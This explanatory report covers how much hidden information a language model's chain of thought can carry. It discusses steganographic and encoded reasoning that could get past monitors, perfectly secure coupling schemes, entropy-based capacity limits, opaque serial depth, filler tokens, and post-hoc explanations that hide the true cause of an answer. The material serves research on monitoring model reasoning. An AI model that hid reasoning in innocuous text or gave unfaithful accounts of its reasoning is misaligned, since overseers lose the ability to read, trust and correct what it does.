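# How much hidden information can text-only reasoning carry beyond its visible meaning?

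## What is a text-only reasoning bottleneck, and what counts as hidden information?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, improves their results on mathematics, planning and other problems that take several steps. A company that runs a model can also check this text for signs of cheating or harmful intent, by hand or with a second model acting as a monitor. The check depends on the words having roughly the same meaning for the model as for the reader. In principle, the same words could also carry information that the reader does not see, and information theory offers a way to measure how much they can carry.

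### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. At each step, it passes all the text so far through a stack of layers that turn it into long lists of numbers, and then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over a dozen words after "My favourite colour is". The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's reasoning and its answer are both produced this way.

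In a text-only bottleneck, written text is the only state that passes from one stage of reasoning to the next. For example, a model might write notes for a fresh copy of itself, which receives only the notes. A single model writing at length comes close to this. It keeps some internal numbers from earlier positions to save work, but it could recompute all of them from the text, so they add no information to it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, compares the arrangement to a network whose hidden state is "externalized as text". Much information is lost when the model samples a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of how models reason about chess, describes this as a collapse of a whole list of numbers into one word, which the model must re-read as ordinary text before it can act on it again. An experimental method called Coconut removes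 the bottleneck by feeding the list of numbers straight back in as the next input, without selecting a word.

Researchers have two main reasons to hope that the bottleneck keeps reasoning legible, both given in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). First, a standard model can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it must produce a token, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Second, a model learns to write by predicting human text, so its tokens should mean about what they mean to people. The paper calls this effect a "natural language prior". Words are also easier to read than lists of activations, as Julian Schulz points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic,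 the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations express the same hope in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle.

It is fragile because neither argument is a proof. The architectural argument shows that some information must be in the text, but not that a person could read it there. The argument from training weakens as developers reward models for correct answers, since the reasoning text then has a purpose other than resembling human writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the pressure from these rewards is still weak compared with the pressure from the original training on human text, but they expect that a large increase could make the reasoning harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility separately from coverage,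 which is whether the text contains the reasoning.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of hidden communication is a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters and the warden reads every one. He allows the letters as long as they look harmless.

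Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, calls the sender Alice, the receiver Bob, and the warden Eve, which are now the usual names in the field. Steganography means hiding a message so that nobody notices there is one. The innocuous letter around the message is the cover text. Eve may know everything about the method except a secret key that Alice and Bob share. Alice succeeds if Bob gets the information and Eve does not become suspicious. Ordinary encryption would make Eve suspicious, because a page of scrambled letters hides what the plan is but reveals that there is one.

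Eve can be a passive monitor, who only reads the text, or an active one, who also changes it before Bob receives it. Wartime censors were active monitors. During the Second World War, one changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" For language models, the equivalent of an active monitor is a paraphraser, a trusted model that rewords text while keeping its meaning.

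A model writing notes to itself has the role of both prisoners. It is Alice when it writes a sentence and Bob when it reads that sentence a few hundred tokens later. The person or program checking the reasoning is Eve. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes how this could work. When several phrasings would suit the user equally well, the model could encode an intermediate step in its choice among them and decode that step later in the same text.

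The analogy is inexact in two ways. Prisoners have to agree on a code before they are separated, whereas a single model writes and reads its reasoning with the same weights (the numbers fixed by its training), so a code acquired in training needs no exchange. Alice also knows her escape plan before she starts writing, but a model halfway through a problem often has not yet computed the value it would need to hide.

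### Bits, entropy and capacity

Suppose Alice can open her letter with any of four equally good sentences, and she and Bob have agreed that each one stands for a different escape route. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Bob would need two such answers to identify the route, so Alice's choice of opening sentence carries two bits.

Entropy extends this to choices that are not evenly balanced. For a choice X whose options x have probabilities p(x), it is

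H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Four options at probability ¼ contribute half a bit each, which gives the same two bits. If Alice normally uses one opening 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. Ordinary prose is full of uneven choices like this, and many are effectively forced. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 models has 262,144 tokens, or 2¹⁸, so a single token could carry at most 18 bits. It would reach that maximum only if every token were equally likely, and the resulting text would be gibberish.

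Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If M is the route and Y is the letter as it arrives, then

I(M;Y) = H(M) − H(M|Y),

where H(M|Y) is the uncertainty about the route that remains after reading. Bob knows the code and has no uncertainty left, so he gains the full two bits. Now let a censor reword the openings so that Bob can tell only which of two pairs the original came from. One bit of uncertainty remains and he gains one bit. If the censor strikes out the opening altogether, he gains nothing.

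Eve sees the same sentence as Bob but doesn't have the code. Four sentences can be assigned to four routes in 24 ways, and if all of them seem equally likely to her, she is as uncertain about the route as before. The opening gives Bob two bits of information about the route and Eve none. Hidden information is therefore always relative to a reader, because it is what someone can learn from a text only if they have the code.

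Capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of using a channel can achieve. Claude Shannon proved that below this rate a sender can make errors as rare as desired by coding over long enough messages, and that above it no code can. With the censor who merges the openings into two pairs, the capacity is one bit per letter, whatever code the prisoners use. Capacity also falls if Alice must keep to her usual 70-10-10-10 habits so that Eve notices no change over many letters. Even an untouched opening then carries only 1.36 bits. Roger and Greenblatt apply the measure to the whole path from the encoder through a paraphraser to the decoder. A figure for hidden capacity is hard to interpret without knowing what the monitor does to the text and how natural the text has to look.

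### Messages, codes and hidden computation

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three behaviours that earlier work often treated as one. One of its test problems is a running sum in which the model keeps only the remainder after division by three. For the inputs 5, 8, 2 and 7, the successive remainders of the sum are 2, 1, 0 and 1.

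In steganographic messaging, the model receives the finished list 2, 1, 0, 1, so it does no arithmetic. It only hides the list in other text, such as advice on repotting a houseplant. The text looks like ordinary gardening advice unless the reader has the code, which recovers the four values. Together they carry at most 6.3 bits.

In encoded reasoning, the model adds up the inputs step by step, writes each remainder as a word with no apparent meaning, and uses that word to work out the next remainder. A monitor cannot follow the sum but can see at once that the text is strange. The warden in Simmons's prison would stop such a text, and Cachin makes the same point about perfectly encrypted letters.

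Steganographic reasoning requires both at the same time. The model gets the four inputs and the question about the houseplant. While writing sensible advice, it has to encode the first remainder in the surface of the text, read it back, add 8, encode the new remainder, and continue to the end. Schulz and colleagues define steganographic reasoning as reasoning about one topic in text that appears to reason about another. In their experiments, models found it much harder to learn than either of the other two.

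The difference between messaging and steganographic reasoning matters a great deal to a monitor. Messaging can pass on a conclusion the model already has, while steganographic reasoning would let the model work through a plan too long to complete without writing anything down, using text the monitor can see. A correct hidden record does not prove that the model reasoned this way, because it may have found all the remainders by latent computation, meaning work in its internal activations, and written them down afterwards, which would still be messaging.

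Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Roger and Greenblatt use "encoded reasoning" for the disguised kind, which they treat as a form of steganography. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Roger treats "encoded reasoning" and "Chain-of-Thought steganography" as synonyms. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed taxonomy, uses "encoded reasoning" as an umbrella term for both steganography and drift into unfamiliar language. Its stated motive is that researchers were talking past each other. Schulz's earlier *Roadmap* (2025) also used "encoded reasoning" as an umbrella term. Skaf and colleagues, in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), apply "steganographic" to a setting that Schulz and colleagues class as encoded reasoning without disguise. The rest of this report uses the 2026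 definitions of Schulz and colleagues because they separate the disguise from the computation.

### Hidden reasoning and unfaithful explanations

Reasoning text can also mislead without hiding anything in its wording. Suppose the user gives the model the sum and adds, "I think the answer is 1." The model answers 1 because of that remark, but writes out four additions that lead to 1. The text omits the real cause, so no decoding key could recover it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps are constructed to justify an answer that was already fixed. It distinguishes a second kind of unfaithful text, in which the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites several studies in which models often produced post-hoc explanations.

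*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides monitoring failures into three kinds. The text may lack the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain that information in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or it may be clear but the monitor still gets it wrong. Unfaithful explanations are failures of the first kind, while encoded and steganographic reasoning are failures of the second.

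The two should also react differently to tampering. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned one model on prompts that already stated the correct answer, so that any reasoning it wrote was post-hoc by design. They trained another on reasoning rewritten with a fixed codebook. One of their measures, which they call necessity, compares the probability p of the model's answer after its reasoning with the probability q of the same answer when the model writes no reasoning:

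necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is about 0.91. If the increase is only from 0.88 to 0.9, the score is about 0.1. Post-hoc reasoning should score near zero because the answer does not depend on it. Encoded reasoning should score high, and rewording it should make the answer less accurate because the code is in the exact wording.

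The categories overlap. Advice on houseplants that encodes a sum doesn't faithfully describe the calculation, and Roger and Greenblatt count hidden reasoning as one kind of unfaithful reasoning. But a monitor has to deal with them differently. Decoding the text can expose a hidden computation, and rewording it can disrupt one. Neither will recover a cause that was never in the text. Finding that cause takes other evidence, such as whether the answer changes when the user's remark is removed.

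## How much reasoning has to pass through the text at all?

Steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning both leave a trace in the text, even if a monitor cannot decode it. A model can also work out part of an answer by latent computation and write nothing about it. How much it can work out this way depends on its architecture. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that does many computations in parallel but only a limited number of steps one after another.

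### Layers and stored activations

A transformer passes each token through the same fixed stack of layers, however hard the question is. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer below, changes it and passes the result up.

An operation called attention lets layers combine information from different positions in the text. At token 50, layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced at tokens 1 to 50. Because the program stores these earlier activations, a result the model worked out at token 20 can affect token 50 even if no word in between mentions it. An ordinary model's reasoning therefore doesn't all have to pass through the text. The stored activations add no information beyond the full text, but they hold intermediate results that a reader cannot see in it. A fresh copy that receives only written notes loses whatever the original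 computed but did not write down.

A later token can use a result stored at an earlier one, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced it. If layer 9 produces a useful value at token 20, only layers 10 and above can use it at token 50, because each layer takes in only what the layer below produced. Each use of a stored result moves the computation up at least one layer, so it reaches the top after at most 26 such steps, however many tokens it has crossed. It can return to the bottom only when the model samples a token, adds it to the text and takes it in as new input. Serial work that needs more steps than the layers provide therefore has to pass through written tokens.

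### Why some problems need a written record

Some problems that look serial can be solved without working step by step. In the running sum from the previous section, a model could find the last remainder without computing the earlier ones. It could add 5, 8, 2 and 7 all at once, get 22, and divide by three, which leaves 1. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so this works for a list of any length.

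In another problem, a model must track a row of five cups, labelled A to E, through a list of shuffles. One shuffle takes the first cup and puts it back after the third, which turns ABCDE into BCADE. Another does the same with the last three cups, which turns BCADE into BCDEA. Applied to ABCDE in the opposite order, the same two shuffles give BDAEC. Because order matters, counting how often each shuffle occurs is no longer enough. The problem is easy for a model that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle, because each step needs only the latest arrangement and the next shuffle. Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking and use it to test whether models can compute inside innocuous text.

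Without a written record, the model has to combine the shuffles inside its layers. It can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, so that eight shuffles take three rounds instead of seven. A thousand take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough sequence will need more rounds of this method than the model can fit in its layers.

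In complexity theory, TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that count. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that one pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰, under standard assumptions about numerical precision. The cup problem, which mathematicians call the word problem of the group A₅, is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as is widely conjectured but not proved, no transformer can solve the cup problem at every length in one pass. A similar limit holds without any conjecture for transformers that store numbers at a fixed precision, which in one pass can do barely better than guessing whether a long random string of bits has an odd number of ones.

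### Replacing the reasoning text

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a limit on the accuracy of any transformer, regardless of its training. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that a circuit of constant depth and reasonable size can reach. It is 100% for the running sum but, if the conjecture holds, practically 1 in 60 for long lists of cup shuffles, which is the chance of guessing correctly among the 60 possible arrangements.

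Suppose someone replaces a model's written reasoning with text that does not depend on it, such as a row of dots or a restatement of the question. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, as He and colleagues prove. Producing the replacement and answering from it takes a fixed number of passes. Each pass is a shallow computation, and a fixed number of shallow computations joined together is still shallow.

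A second theorem covers attempts to produce the reasoning itself by a shallow computation. Let η be the total variation distance between the imitation and the model's own reasoning, which is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

accuracy with reasoning − ceiling ≤ η.

If a model scores 0.9 on a task where shallow computation can score at most 0.3, every shallow imitation of its reasoning differs from the real reasoning by at least 0.6. He and colleagues also prove that a shallow computation can read the answer from the finished reasoning as accurately as the model does, because the model needs only one more pass to answer. Any serial work beyond what a shallow computation can do must therefore already be in the text.

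Small transformers trained on the A₅ problem solved every length tested, up to 128 steps, when they wrote a running record. When researchers replaced the record with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, against 1.67% for guessing. Other models learned to answer without any record. They could track about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

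The depth limit cannot explain some of the other failures, which probably come from what the models learned. Small models did no better than guessing when they recorded the arrangement less often than after every step, although a four-layer model can combine about 30 steps in one pass. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, given the problem in words and filler in place of reasoning, scored at most 3% on as few as four steps. They did equally badly on similar problems whose ceiling is 100%. If a two-layer model can track eight steps, these models are deep enough to track four.

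He and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler on mathematics benchmarks, where the ceiling is unknown. This lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the harder AIME 2024. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their reasoning. These losses show that the models needed to write to reach many of their answers, but not which written steps they needed, because erasing the reasoning also erases any answer stated in it. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its reasoning on AIME 2024, it answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

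### What filler tokens add

A row of dots does not help with a long list of cup shuffles, but it can help with other problems. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short string of digits, and the items were added digit by digit modulo 10. With 12 items, models that answered immediately scored 66%, close to chance, while models that first produced a row of dots scored 100%.

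The dots carry no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions to compute in. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of items, and the next layer can check whether a third item matches that pair. At the answer position, the model can then check whether any pair had a match. The pairs are independent, so the model can process them all at once. More dots allow more parallel computation but not more sequential steps, and Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰.

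Learning to use filler was also hard, and the models needed training examples that split the problem into independent parts. In eight of nine runs, training on worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not carry over to filler. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

Newer models do gain from filler tokens, without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. In their own tests, filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. When they replaced the stored activations at the dots in one problem with those from another, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th among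 the model's candidates. The model gave that answer in only 6% of cases, but its answer changed in 35%, so the activations at the dots affected the result.

Intermediate values appeared at the dots in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model answered immediately. This looks like one ordinary pass spread over more positions, as the theory predicts, although Brauer and colleagues made the comparison on only one task. The values were fairly easy to find with access to the activations. In the equation problems that DeepSeek V3 solved, the value of the intermediate variable was among the top two decoded numbers 82% of the time.

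The gains from filler vary widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports tests of 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either. The gains were small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. Some may not come from extra computation, because filler still helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication after the researchers blocked the filler positions from taking in the question. Filler can also help a model follow an instruction that the visible text never mentions. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the true product was odd, and filler raised the share of odd products where it did so from 33.5% to 44.5%. Filler did not significantly improve performance on two harder rules.

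### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how much a model can do in sequence, because one design may pack far more into a layer than another. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. They treat the model as a circuit of simple gates, such as an addition or a multiplication, each with at most two inputs. They mark the points that people can interpret, which for an ordinary model are its tokens. For the function f that leads from marked points to the next one,

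depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the longest path through C).

The number of gates in C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge lookup table would make any function look shallow. The model's opaque serial depth is the largest such value across all marked points.

Nobody can search through all possible circuits, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Gemma 3 1B, for example, often has to add 1,152 numbers. Adding them in pairs takes 11 rounds. By counting every operation in this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a depth of 169 for each of the 22 layers whose attention covers only the last 512 tokens. The other four layers cover the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens and have a depth of 181 each. Converting tokens to numbers at the start and producing the output at the end add 48:

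22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

The researchers also wrote a program that finds a bound in seconds, although its results are about 28% higher than those by hand.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Most of the depth of 4,490 comes from adding up long lists of numbers, so it does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. There is no known rate for converting gates into such steps. The figure is also only an upper limit, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and a trained model may use much less depth than it has.

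Brown-Cohen and colleagues also applied their program to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had about as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B, but the bound on its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison is weak evidence because the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers (28, compared with 48) and a much shorter context (512 tokens, compared with 128,000).

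### Architectures that bypass the text

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a stricter rule. A point counts if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, such as text or code, by imitating it in pre-training. The model must also not use kinds of output that it did not learn this way, and its developers must not have modified it to treat the output as another type of data. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer will run the model can apply the rule before training starts.

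The two groups disagree about some designs, including one that feeds a weighted blend of several possible tokens back into the model instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues do not, so under their rule each such step adds another full pass to the depth. For most other designs, the results depend on what the model passes from one step to the next. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the length of the lists of numbers.

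| Design | What passes between steps | How depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Looped transformer | Activations, sent through the same layers again | One pass × number of loops |
| Latent reasoning, as in Coconut | A list of numbers in place of a token | One pass × number of steps |
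| Opaque memory | Stored activations that the model can read and rewrite | No limit from L, T and D |
| Text diffusion with text-only drafts | Complete drafts, which the model revises | One pass |

Sheffield and colleagues also count gates differently. They allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers as a single gate, which lets them merge several operations into one. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of 4,490, although the model is the same. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method. For a standard transformer with context length S, theirs gives roughly

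depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the context adds only one per layer.

By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of standard transformers to double only every three or four years if past trends in computing power continue. A model that took 1,000 latent steps between words would multiply its depth by 1,000 immediately. Closed models are harder to assess. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models, and some reports suggest that it is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its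 immediate predecessors, but they do not know whether this made its reasoning harder to monitor.

The measure can also make a model look worse than it is. One routine in DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds 12,200 to the model's depth, although each run only rescales 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### Written steps can still be unreadable

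A model can have a low opaque serial depth and still write reasoning that people can't understand. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, the depth stays the same even if training gradually turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. They chose this deliberately because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will be. The theorems of He and colleagues likewise apply to reasoning in any language or code. In the cup problem, a model could record each arrangement as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. The record would be just as useful to the model, and erasing it would do just as much damage, but a reader without the key could not follow it.

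Some harmful actions also need little serial reasoning, as Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge, so a model might plan them without writing anything down. According to the depth argument, a model making longer plans has to do some of the work in the text, though it could in principle still disguise that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can support steganographic computation that no monitor could detect, and they expect enough fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to do it.

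## How many hidden bits could a page of reasoning hold?

A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters, or 750 tokens at a typical four characters per token. Gemma 3's vocabulary would allow 18 bits per token if every token were equally likely, so the loosest limit on what the page could hide is 750 × 18 = 13,500 bits.

Many programs that run models also exclude unlikely tokens, commonly allowing only the 50 most likely at each step. This lowers the limit to log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits per token, and to about 4,200 bits for the page. But a model could reach this limit only by choosing all 50 tokens equally often, and if it did that after "The capital of France is", it would soon stop making sense. A realistic limit must account for how often each token normally appears.

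### Why entropy sets the limit

Researchers call a scheme for hiding messages perfectly secure if it leaves the distribution of the text unchanged. Over many pages, every wording then appears exactly as often as it would without a message, so no statistical test can tell pages with a hidden message from pages without one. Under such a scheme, a page cannot carry more hidden bits than its own entropy.

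The proof is short. Let M be the message, K the secret key that Alice and Bob share, and Y the page. If Bob can always recover M from Y and K, then

H(M) = I(M;Y|K) ≤ H(Y|K) ≤ H(Y).

Bob learns nothing about the message from the key alone, so everything he learns must come from the page. This is the first step, where I(M;Y|K) is the information the page gives about the message to someone who has the key. This information cannot exceed his uncertainty about the page before he reads it, H(Y|K). Having the key cannot increase that uncertainty, so H(Y|K) is at most H(Y). Because the page has the same distribution as ordinary text, H(Y) is the entropy of ordinary text.

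Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove the same limit using compression in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Shannon showed that nobody can compress data below its entropy on average. If a page could hold a message larger than the page's entropy, compressing the page would also compress the message below its entropy, which is impossible.

Entropy is also easy to measure for text that a model writes, because the entropy of a page is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

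H(Y) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂|Y₁) + H(Y₃|Y₁,Y₂) + …

The model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the entropy at each position, add up the results and average over many texts.

The word "mistrust" can be a single token or two, "mis" and "trust", and a reader who sees only the characters cannot tell which the model produced. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that for such a reader, the limit on hidden information is the entropy of the visible text, which is never higher than that of the tokens. A model rereading its own reasoning receives the tokens themselves, so its limit is still the entropy of the tokens.

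### How a sender can approach the limit

Alice from the prisoners' problem opens 70% of her letters in one way and 10% in each of three others, so her choice of opening has an entropy of 1.36 bits. Suppose she wants to send one of ten equally likely messages. She can assign seven of them to her usual opening and one to each of the other three. The openings then appear with their normal frequencies, but the message determines which one she uses.

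If Bob sees a rare opening, he knows the message at once. If he sees the usual one, seven candidates remain, and later sentences can narrow them down. On average he gains

0.7 × log₂(10/7) + 0.3 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1.36 bits,

which is the whole entropy of the opening.

Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a coupling. It links two random quantities, here the message M and the opening X, without changing the distribution of either. The information it conveys is

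I(M;X) = H(M) + H(X) − H(M,X),

where H(M,X) is the entropy of the pair. Since H(M) and H(X) are fixed, the best coupling is the one that makes H(M,X) as small as possible, called a minimum-entropy coupling. How much it conveys depends on how well the message fits the options. If Alice's message is a single coin flip, the best coupling conveys only 0.40 bits per opening, because her usual opening is so common that she has to use it for both results. Longer messages give her more ways to match the frequencies. Feng and colleagues count iMEC, a coder based on this idea, among the state of the art.

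In practice, these schemes rely on computer-generated random numbers, so they are secure only against an observer with limited computing power. The sender and receiver also need access to the same model and its full list of probabilities at every step. With that access, software can come close to the entropy limit. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) reports a method that used 98% of the available entropy with one model and 99% with another. Seven earlier methods used between 40% and 91% with the same models.

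### Wang and Moulin's capacity formulas

The argument so far assumes that Alice writes the whole text herself and that the monitor only reads it. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin also worked out the capacity under other conditions. In their notation, S is one symbol of the cover text, X is the symbol Alice sends in its place, and Y is the symbol Bob receives. Perfect security requires X to have the same distribution as S. The capacity C is in bits per symbol.

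With a passive monitor, Y is the same as X. If Alice is also free to write whatever she likes, the capacity is the entropy of the cover text:

C = H(S).

This is the natural case for a language model, which produces its own cover text. In other settings, Alice has to start from an existing text and may change it only slightly. The capacity is then

C = max H(X|S).

H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the sent symbol that remains once the original is known, so it measures how much freedom Alice has in choosing what to send. The maximum is over all ways of replacing symbols that preserve the distribution and keep the average change within a limit, D₁. Suppose the cover text is a string of fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, and Alice may change 10% of them. Her capacity is h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits per symbol, where h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. Changing 10% of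 the symbols gives her nearly half the full capacity because the positions of the changes also carry information.

An active monitor may change the text as well, up to an average limit D₂. The general formula is

C = max min [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)].

U is an auxiliary variable representing the codeword Alice picks for her message. I(U;Y) measures how much information the received symbol gives about the codeword. I(U;S) is the rate lost by fitting the codeword to a cover text that Alice did not choose and Bob has never seen. Alice chooses how U and X depend on S to maximize I(U;Y) − I(U;S), while staying within D₁ and leaving the distribution unchanged. The monitor then chooses the most damaging changes that D₂ allows, hence the minimum. U may take as many values as Alice finds useful.

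If Alice writes her own text, she has no existing text to fit, and the formula reduces to

C = min I(S;Y).

If the symbols are fair coin flips and a monitor may change 20% of them, the capacity is 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits per symbol, down from 1 bit. If Alice must also start from an existing string and may change only 40% of it, the capacity is h(0.4) − h(0.2) ≈ 0.25 bits per symbol. The capacity falls to zero if the monitor may change half the symbols.

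Unlike practical schemes, these results hold even against a monitor with unlimited computing power. But Wang and Moulin assume that the symbols of the cover text are independent of each other, while every word in a chain of reasoning depends on the words before it. For a passive monitor, replacing H(S) with the average entropy per token easily fixes this. An active monitor is harder to handle because the limit D₂ counts changes symbol by symbol, and a paraphraser can change nearly every word while keeping the meaning. Researchers therefore have to measure experimentally how much hidden information survives rewriting.

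### What the measurements show

In a 2023 study, Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers from Llama 2, an open model now several generations old. Its answers to mathematics questions averaged 521 bits in 807 bytes, and its answers to general questions averaged 783 bits in 1,274 bytes. (A byte is one character of plain English text.) These averages equal 646 and 615 bits per 1,000 bytes, or roughly 2.5 bits per token.

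Newer measurements are lower. In April 2026, Pang and Bai found an average of 0.82 bits per token in ordinary answers from Mistral v0.3 and 1.56 bits in answers from Qwen2. Both are chat models with about 7 billion parameters, and neither was new at the time.

Reasoning text is even more uneven than ordinary answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit in machine learning (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the average must be at least

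0.2 × 0.672 × 1.44 ≈ 0.19 bits per token.

This is a minimum, because it counts the most uncertain fifth at its lowest possible value and everything else as zero. The true average could be several times higher.

| Basis | Bits per token | Bits per page |
|---|---|---|
| All 262,144 tokens equally likely | 18 | 13,500 |
| The top 50 tokens equally likely | 5.6 | 4,200 |
| Entropy of Llama 2 answers | about 2.5 | 1,850–1,940 |
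| Entropy of Qwen2 answers | 1.56 | 1,170 |
| Entropy of Mistral v0.3 answers | 0.82 | 620 |
| Entropy of Qwen3-8B reasoning | at least 0.19 | at least 145 |

The page totals are rough because the number of tokens on a page depends on the model and on how much of the text is mathematics. Even so, the entropy limit is far below what the vocabulary alone would allow. The lowest total is still enough for a 128-bit encryption key, and much more than the 6.3 bits in the four remainders from the running sum. Reasoning can also run much longer than a page. At 0.19 bits per token, 20,000 tokens would have nearly 3,900 bits of entropy.

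Most of this entropy is concentrated at a few points. Wang and colleagues found that the most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which determine where the reasoning goes next. The most predictable were often the ends of words, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. So some of the entropy is in what the model says, not just how it words it.

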